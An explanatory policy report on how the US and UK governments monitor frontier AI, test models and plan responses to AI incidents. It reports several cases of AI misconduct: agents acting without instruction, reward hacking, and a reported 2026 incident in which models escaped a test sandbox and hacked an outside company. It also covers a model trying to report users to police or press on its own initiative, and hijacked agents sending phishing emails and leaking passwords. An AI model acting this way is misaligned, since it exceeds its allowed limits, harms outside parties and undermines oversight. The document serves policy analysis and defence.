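# How governments monitor AI risks, prepare for emergencies and respond to incidents

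## What governments need to know and do about AI emergencies

AI emergency preparedness is the branch of public policy that deals with serious harm from AI. It covers how officials find out that a new system is dangerous, which powers they can use against it, and who takes charge once harm has begun. Most of the field's plans, laws and real incidents date from 2025 and 2026, and many come from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

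Preparing for AI emergencies is hard because companies and governments know different things. A handful of companies build the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), and their engineers know best what a model can do and where it is weak. Governments have intelligence on hostile states, expertise in nuclear and biological weapons, the legal power to compel or forbid, and the emergency services. AI risk is "a public problem in private hands", according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in November 2025. The report contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which government laboratories such as Los Alamos took the lead in developing. American private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, while the Commerce Department's Center for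 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, had between $10 million and $20 million in fiscal year 2025.

Governments and AI companies need each other's help to assess nuclear risks from AI models. Since early 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has worked on such assessments of Claude with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile. A thorough assessment requires both the government's classified knowledge and access to the company's model.

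### Four capacities

A government needs four things to handle AI emergencies. *Situational awareness* is the ability to detect and understand new AI capabilities and risks in time to act. *Policy agility* is the ability to change rules or use existing powers quickly as the evidence changes. *Incident response* means detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from a harmful event. *Preparedness* consists of the plans, staff, legal powers and exercises that officials put in place before an emergency. It is useful to treat preparedness separately because outsiders can check for plans and staff before an emergency, although Egan and colleagues treat it as the combination of the other three.

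Suppose a company trains a model that can find and exploit flaws in software that hospitals use, and government testers discover this before the model is released. The discovery does little good unless officials can get the flaws repaired or the release postponed within days. If criminals attack anyway, responders need to know which hospitals run the software and whom to call at the company at any hour. This all depends on someone having hired the testers, settled the legal powers and rehearsed the call months earlier. After the attack, testers can use what the responders learned to decide what to look for in the next model.

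Governments struggle to make policy as fast as AI advances. A US federal regulation typically takes two to three years from proposal to final text. By comparison, Egan and colleagues note that the length of software tasks AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days in 2025 between President Trump's order for an AI policy plan and the plan's delivery.

### Four kinds of event

The term "AI incident" covers events that call for quite different responders. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a May workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency that houses CAISI. The categories are incidents in which an AI system is attacked and incidents in which its use or failure causes harm. Planning for emergencies needs a finer division than this.

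*An attack on an AI system* compromises its security. An attacker might steal a copy of the model, plant false examples in its training data, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. Raunak and Cihon take their working definition from an existing federal playbook. The definition covers any unlawful act that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its information. Cybersecurity teams already know how to do most of the work of handling such attacks.

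*Misuse* is when a person uses an AI model to cause harm while the model works as built and the system's security is intact. For example, a criminal might ask for help with a biological weapon, or a state agency might open many accounts with an AI provider and use them to run a hacking campaign. Authorities can pursue the culprit, and the provider can close the accounts. But the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and the provider may never hear about the harm.

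*An ordinary malfunction* involves no hostile party. For example, a model might produce false information that sounds confident, or fail while being used to help run a power grid. The remedy is mostly engineering, along with a fallback for whatever service the model supported.

The remaining kind is *an agent acting without instruction*. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. It may take significant actions that nobody asked for and that breach the limits its operator set. Raunak and Cihon's slides list two related behaviors under malfunction, "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", which both mean meeting the letter of a goal in a way its designers did not intend. This kind merits a separate heading because the agent can keep going, adapt to obstacles and reach the computers of people who have no dealings with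 its operator, and because there is no human attacker to deter or arrest. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment, gained internet access without authorization and hacked an outside company, which CNAS described as the first publicly known incident of its kind.

Later federal guidance formally calls such an event an "SI control incident". A White House executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, made "super intelligence" (SI) the official term for artificial intelligence, so US officials use it in documents after that date. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI.

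Some events will fit more than one of these categories. If someone steals a model and uses it for fraud, the incident is both an attack and a misuse. In the first hours, responders may not know which kind of incident they face or, as Egan and colleagues point out, whether AI is involved at all.

### What the United States already had

The American government's cyber defence agency, plan for large cyber incidents, reporting law and disaster relief system all predate any AI-specific plan, and each would cover some AI events.

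The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the private owners of power grids, hospitals, pipelines and other critical infrastructure. Its strongest tools are Binding Operational Directives, which require agencies to fix known weaknesses within days or weeks, and Emergency Directives, which can require action within hours. In 2024, for example, CISA gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a remote-access product after its maker disclosed a critical flaw.

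The directives cover the civilian government's systems, including those that private firms run on its behalf. They do not cover the national security systems of the military or the intelligence agencies, or private firms' other systems. If a rogue agent were running on the servers of an AI developer or a cloud company, CISA could offer help and publish warnings, but it could not use a directive to order the machines switched off.

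CISA also brings companies and agencies together through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. In June 2024 the collaborative ran an exercise on AI with the FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and foreign observers. It held another that September, and in January 2025 CISA published an AI cybersecurity playbook based on both. The playbook describes how companies can voluntarily share information with the agency.

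The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 covers the largest events. Under the plan, the FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security (today through CISA) helps the victims, and the Director of National Intelligence provides intelligence. A standing Cyber Response Group of senior officials meets between crises. In a crisis it can set up a temporary coordination group, as it did after the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which hackers got into federal networks through a software supplier. The plan would suit a theft of model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model, but it would work poorly where no computer has been compromised, such as when a chatbot helps someone plan a poisoning. Officials made no substantive revisions to the plan for eight years. They published a draft update in late 2024 but, according to Egan and colleagues, had not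 adopted a final text as of 1 November 2025.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires covered companies in critical infrastructure sectors to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that one has occurred, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. The requirement takes effect only once CISA has issued a final rule, which also determines which companies are covered. The Act's definition of a cyber incident is a more serious limit for AI. It excludes events that "imminently, but not actually" endanger a system, so companies don't have to report near-misses, in which harm was foreseeable but did not occur. A developer whose model helped a criminal would not have to report that either, because the developer itself has not suffered a cyber incident. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the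 hospital would have an incident to report, but it might not know that an AI agent was responsible.

The Stafford Act of 1988 is the legal basis for general disaster response. The president declares a major disaster or an emergency, usually at a state governor's request, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency then coordinates aid and pays for much of it. The Act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, regardless of cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A failure of hospital computers or payment systems does not fit this definition. The president has more discretion to declare an emergency, but that makes a narrower range of aid available. Both kinds of declaration provide help with the consequences of an incident. The agency can bring generators to a city without power, whatever caused the outage, but it cannot work out what an AI model is doing or stop it.

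Presidents also have broader emergency powers, but these have limits too. Declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act gives the president access to more than 130 statutory powers. Presidents have most often used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, invoking it in 65 of 71 declared emergencies by Egan and colleagues' count. It applies only to threats that arise wholly or substantially outside the United States, so it would be poorly suited to a model that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, but its main authorities expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them a month later.

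The government had also lost the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major breaches and published its findings. The board was set up in 2022 with up to 20 members from agencies and companies. Its best-known investigation covered a 2023 breach in which Chinese state-backed hackers read US government email through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft first gave a wrong account of the cause, and in April 2024 the board blamed a chain of avoidable errors by the company. But the board's members served part-time, it could not compel evidence, and it finished only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed the members in early 2025.

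### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) was the administration's first broad statement on these matters. Most of it is about winning a technological race through faster building permits, more electricity and exports of American systems, but three passages deal with emergencies.

The White House gave CAISI the lead on evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The centre was to test frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers, drawing on other agencies for expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House reasoned that American models are ahead, so the dangerous capabilities they show today are ones adversaries will soon have. CAISI was also to examine foreign AI systems used in the American economy for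 hidden backdoors and other malicious behaviour. Federal agencies were to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers.

The Department of Homeland Security was to establish an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Many industries already have such centres, in which member firms exchange warnings about threats with one another and with the government. The department was also to write guidance on AI-specific vulnerabilities, and agencies were to share what they knew of such vulnerabilities with companies where appropriate.

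Under the passage on incident response, NIST, including CAISI, was to work with industry so that standards and response teams take account of AI, as do the "fly-away kits" of equipment that teams carry to a site. CISA was to revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow in a cyber incident so that they require each agency's head of information security to consult its chief AI officer and, where appropriate, CAISI.

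All of these items are listed as "recommended policy actions", and the three passages contain no deadlines or funding. Cybersecurity Dive doubted at the time that the agencies could carry them out, since NIST had been losing AI and cyber researchers and CISA had been through layoffs. That doubt had some basis, at least on incident response. Ten months later, at the May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon were still asking the audience whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differ from others at all. They announced future work on attacks against AI systems and, separately, on misuse and malfunction. OpenAI made its disclosure two months later.

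### The CNAS report and its recommendations

Egan and colleagues accept the Action Plan's aims but argue that, although it helps agencies share information, it does not settle what happens when that information shows that current policy is dangerously inadequate.

Their case for a larger federal role starts with developers' incentives. Leading US developers have published frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities, but these are voluntary, and developers have more to lose by following them as the capabilities become real. Google promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on its systems, but it published a brief description of Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after launching the model, and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after the launch. Disclosure can also hurt a developer. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, in tests that encouraged initiative, often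 tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or the press. The company was criticised for this, although later tests found similar behaviour in several competitors' models. One frontier developer reportedly received legal advice against working with the government on weapons-related assessments, because doing so might lead to liability and regulation.

The report acknowledges, however, that OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers early access to their models, and that both companies said the testers had found weaknesses in their defences. Egan and colleagues therefore want the government to prepare compulsory measures, including testing, but keep them in reserve. They also worry about heavy regulation, and argue that if policymakers had followed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, the country would have lost major advances because of speculation.

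They also argue that preparation protects the AI industry. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, yet together with Chernobyl it turned the public against nuclear power, and American regulators approved no new reactor for more than 30 years. They suggest that one frightening AI incident could do the same to AI. The comparison has some merit but is weaker than they make it, because orders for American reactors had begun to fall before 1979 as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

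The report makes nine recommendations, most of them addressed to the White House, Congress and CISA.

| Capacity | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 1. Make CAISI the government's centre of technical AI expertise, name it the lead agency on AI risks, and fund it adequately. |
| Situational awareness | 2. Improve the flow of information from developers: pass a law to protect AI whistleblowers, and plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements fail. |
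| Policy agility | 3. Create a working group on AI and national security under the White House science office and the National Security Council. |
| Policy agility | 4. Write contingency plans for AI risk scenarios, setting out the available powers and who must hear of a problem. |
| Policy agility | 5. Have that working group report regularly to Congress, quarterly to begin with. |
| Policy agility | 6. Align policy on known AI risks with allies and partners. |
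| Incident response | 7. Connect the responders in advance: involve AI companies in revising CISA's playbooks, admit them to the AI-ISAC, and hold regular exercises with companies and nonprofits. |
| Incident response | 8. Set up a body to review incidents afterwards, with full-time members and the power to compel evidence. |
| Incident response | 9. Work out good practice for responding to incidents with other countries, adversaries included. |

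Egan and colleagues estimate that CAISI needs $59.2 million a year: $34.2 million for 100 staff, at about $342,000 each including overheads, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. Pay is a large part of the problem. The best-paid AI evaluation post in NIST's 2025 budget request had a salary of $164,000, while OpenAI was offering evaluators between $200,000 and $370,000, plus shares.

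The report does not fully resolve a difficulty with Recommendation 2, which says the government should make reporting compulsory if evidence emerges that voluntary sharing is failing. Such a failure would also deprive officials of that evidence, so they may learn of it only through an accident. The whistleblower law would partly address this by giving officials a source of information that does not pass through company management. Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced such a bill in May 2025, but it had not moved beyond committee by November.

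Another gap is in how incidents are defined. Egan and colleagues want CISA's revised playbooks to distinguish attacks on AI systems, attacks carried out with AI, and failures or misuse that threaten infrastructure or national security. They mention loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system, among the dangers that deserve attention. But an agent that breaks into a stranger's network without being asked to fits their scheme only as a "failure", the same category as a faulty sensor. The playbooks that CISA was to revise are also written for malicious activity by human adversaries.

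## How the US government tests frontier models

The US government had already tried compulsory reporting once when Egan and colleagues suggested keeping it in reserve. In October 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. Since then federal officials have relied mainly on voluntary agreements between the developers and CAISI. The centre has done careful work on a small budget. But in June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing, and in the autumn its officials were asked to report informally to the White House.

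### Compulsory reporting, 2023 to 2025

Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2023) invoked the Defense Production Act of 1950 and gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from every company that was building, or planned to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered large general-purpose models that could perform, or easily be adapted to perform, tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

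Each company had to describe its training plans, state who held the model weights, and explain how it protected both. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers and look for flaws. NIST was to write guidance for those tests, and until it did, companies had to report what they had found about a model's potential to help with biological weapons, discover and exploit software flaws, be used to influence real or virtual events, and copy or spread itself. Owners of large computing clusters separately had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

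Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. He did this under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by sending developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, BIS proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), with slightly different thresholds for clusters.

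| What triggers a report | Order of October 2023 | Rule proposed in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run, most models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Training run, mainly biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | The same, through a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | 10²⁰ operations a second, in a single data centre, with links of over 100 gigabits a second | More than 10²⁰ operations a second, with links of over 300 gigabits a second |

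The proposed rule would have required a company to email BIS every quarter, listing any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. It would then have 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven to clarify anything still in doubt. A company that fell below the thresholds would have to keep confirming this for seven quarters. BIS thought that at most 15 companies were then above the thresholds and estimated that complying would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. It also noted that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule would mainly cover the next generation.

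The legal basis was the weak point. The Defense Production Act allows the government to study whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, radar and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable, whether hostile actors could tamper with them, and whether adversaries could turn them into weapons. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, called this an overreach, arguing that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible crises of supply and production and that its definition of national defence was too narrow to support regulation of AI. BIS had a stronger case for asking whether the armed forces could depend on a model than for asking whether a terrorist could use one, since the second question has little to do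 with what industry can supply.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The proposed rule was meant to carry out that order, so the dispute no longer needed to be settled.

### What a compute threshold can tell officials

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic that goes into training a model. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they have a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is exactly the figure in Biden's definition of a large cluster. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so assume that the company gets 40% of the maximum. If training takes 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is:

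100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

That is three and a half times the threshold for reporting a model. The run would cross the line on its 29th day.

An inspector could check this calculation without seeing the model. Invoices show how many chips the company bought, the manufacturer publishes their speed, and logs and electricity bills show how long they ran. The utilisation figure is the least certain part, but values from 30% to 50% give 2.6 to 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the company has to report at any value in that range. The company can also do the calculation before training begins, when there is no model to test.

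The amount of computation used to train a model does not measure its danger, which depends on what the model learned. Biden's threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than his general threshold because a narrow model trained on genetic sequences might be hazardous after far less computation. As training methods improve, developers may reach the same ability with a fraction of the operations and stay below the threshold. They can make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each problem, and neither adds to the training total. They can also train a small model on the answers of a large one with little computation. Conversely, a company that used 10²⁶ operations on a failed model would have to report it, even if the model posed little danger.

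BIS planned to update the thresholds as technology advanced, which would have helped with the objection about better training methods but not with the others. These objections apply mostly to judging a model by its compute. In Biden's scheme, compute only determined which companies had to answer questions, and the answers included test results. In January 2025, officials lost the right to ask those questions and early notice of which companies to ask. A developer with no legal duty to report can decide when to tell CAISI about a new model.

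### Testing by agreement

The voluntary system began under President Biden. His administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023, and the institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. He also told it to represent American interests against "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments. Lutnick presented this as a break with the past, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the main job as more or less the same. The centre would still test models,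 help to write voluntary standards and be industry's main contact in government. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the administration's new vocabulary.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and the centre renegotiated the two older ones to fit Trump's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing before a model's release and further assessment afterwards.

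Developers often give the centre a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of chemistry if it refuses to discuss nerve agents. Anyone who stole the model's weights could train it to stop refusing, as could anyone who downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. Testing the modified version gives officials an idea of the worst case, and they can test the normal version to see how well its safeguards hold.

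CAISI cannot supply all the expertise for this itself, so much of it comes from the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from across the government that CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (November 2024) lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (which later gained a role in designating dangerous models); the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They develop tests together and lend staff and equipment.

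The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Tests related to nuclear weapons probably have to be classified, since both a realistic question and its correct answer may be secret. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the results.

The government also uses CAISI's tests in purchasing. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, to support the evaluation of models for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies. Purchasing tests give the government some leverage without a new law, but only over what it buys.

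None of this requires developers to submit a model for testing or to delay releasing one that performs badly. Trump's executive order of June 2026 widened national security oversight of advanced models but did not require licensing or clearance before release, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### What the centre found about DeepSeek

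CAISI's evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, show what CAISI can do when it publishes its results. The evaluations use American models as the baseline.

In September 2025 the centre reported on three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It tested them on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model was ahead on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where that model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

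The security tests included hijacking attacks, which use hidden instructions to divert an agent from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. Testers also sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt so that a model's safeguards fail. R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests and the American models with 8%. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

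Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking figures are a good reason for companies not to build agents on R1-0528 without extra protection. The jailbreak figures are less useful for judging the risk from criminals, because criminals can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

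The second evaluation, in April 2026, was of DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covered capability and cost but did not repeat the tests of hijacking and jailbreaks. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks were held out, so their tasks were unlikely to be in the models' training data. One was a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a working program in another programming language.

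| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
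| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |

To turn such scores into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, much as an examiner might compare pupils who sat different papers by accounting for how hard the questions were. CAISI weighted the five fields equally and put ability on a scale like chess ratings, where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

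CAISI concluded from these ratings that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, on a level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI had fixed its list before seeing any results, and DeepSeek's model did worst on tests that were missing from the company's report. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out an error in its own set-up. A developer's choice of benchmarks can make its model look better even if every score is accurate, which is one of the best arguments for having a public body run such tests.

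The eight-month figure is an average across fields in which the gap varies widely. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics, but GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many hacking challenges as V4 Pro. An official worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the hacking score alone, though that score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the challenges and inferred the rest.

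CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks it could compare. The differences ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Seven months earlier, CAISI had found the American side cheaper, although it was comparing different models. CAISI evidently could still publish results that Lutnick might not have liked.

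Neither evaluation reveals much about how agents behave while they work. Benchmarks of this type usually record whether the model finished the task. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake along the way, which only a record of every step would reveal. In the control incidents that came to light in 2026, the steps the agents took matter more than whether they finished the task.

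### Money, leadership and the White House

The evaluation of V4 Pro came out on 1 May 2026. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented Trump's new executive order, the Hindustan Times reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, citing people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued testing models. The centre had also removed its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on instructions from White House officials. Some in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and saw the publishing halt as a bid by Cairncross for more control. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving the centre's role.

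CAISI's leadership had been unstable since the spring. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. The Associated Press reported that he was fired, while the Hindustan Times reported that the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent head in early November.

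The centre also had little money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the cost per head that Egan and colleagues used in their estimate, that would pay for 29 people and leave nothing for computers. Estimates of its British counterpart's budget range from almost six to about eight times the centre's. A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a basis in law and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that sum because nobody could yet say exactly what it would require. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at a hearing in July that CAISI could use more resources.

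In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing a story in The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) cited two former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two articles may describe the same arrangement. Both rely on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

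Critics fear that political staff will alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter invites secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. But some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

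A good argument for moving CAISI closer to decision-makers is that independence had not given it much influence. In the summer of 2026 the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models and delayed an OpenAI release. The centre played only a peripheral part in those decisions, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, although it seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the company had to take it offline. Neither government officials nor the companies are legally required to listen to the centre. Its staff will at least find it easier to be heard if they work near the people making the decisions. The argument that the move could bring more money is less convincing, since Congress controls the budget and Kratsios had already backed an increase before the reported move.

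However, proximity to the White House does not reduce the risk that someone softens a finding before it reaches the president, and the halt on publication makes that harder to catch. In September 2025 anyone could compare Lutnick's claims about DeepSeek with the centre's figures. Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the reports had stopped. If the centre advised the White House privately and still published what it safely could, it would meet most of the objections on both sides. It would have to keep some results about weapons secret, but it could publish comparisons of prices or mathematics scores.

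The purpose of the government's testers is also unclear if companies choose their own. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, raised this with the Associated Press, noting that the largest developers are being encouraged to set up internal evaluations or hire outside firms. A developer can limit what an outside firm sees, or dismiss it. The administration has since moved further towards having companies choose their own testers. Under deadlines the White House announced on 3 December, companies that signed its voluntary safety accord are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

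## The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has several times the budget of its American counterpart and still publishes its results, but it too depends on developers' consent. When the government founded AISI in November 2023, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge.

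### Access, money and staff

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Developers benefit from cooperating because AISI's tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Like CAISI, AISI can test models with their safeguards switched off.

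On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and Anthropic did not explain why. Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

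AISI continued to have access to new models. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before the model's release in September, and by December it had also tested the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. But the request showed that AISI needs the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies.

AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, judging by a comparison with CAISI's budget in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical staff into government. It also funds research outside the institute. AISI and its partners have assembled £27 million for work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

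AISI publishes its findings in blog posts, technical papers and a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also has direct links to the prime minister. When the first Trends Report came out, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham's office published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day, and he quoted it to a committee of MPs.

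### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI measures models' hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the models try to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from finding out what is on the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The range tests whether a model can keep a long operation going, while shorter exercises test one skill at a time.

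In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. With only ten attempts, the results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

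Later models did better, on harder ranges.

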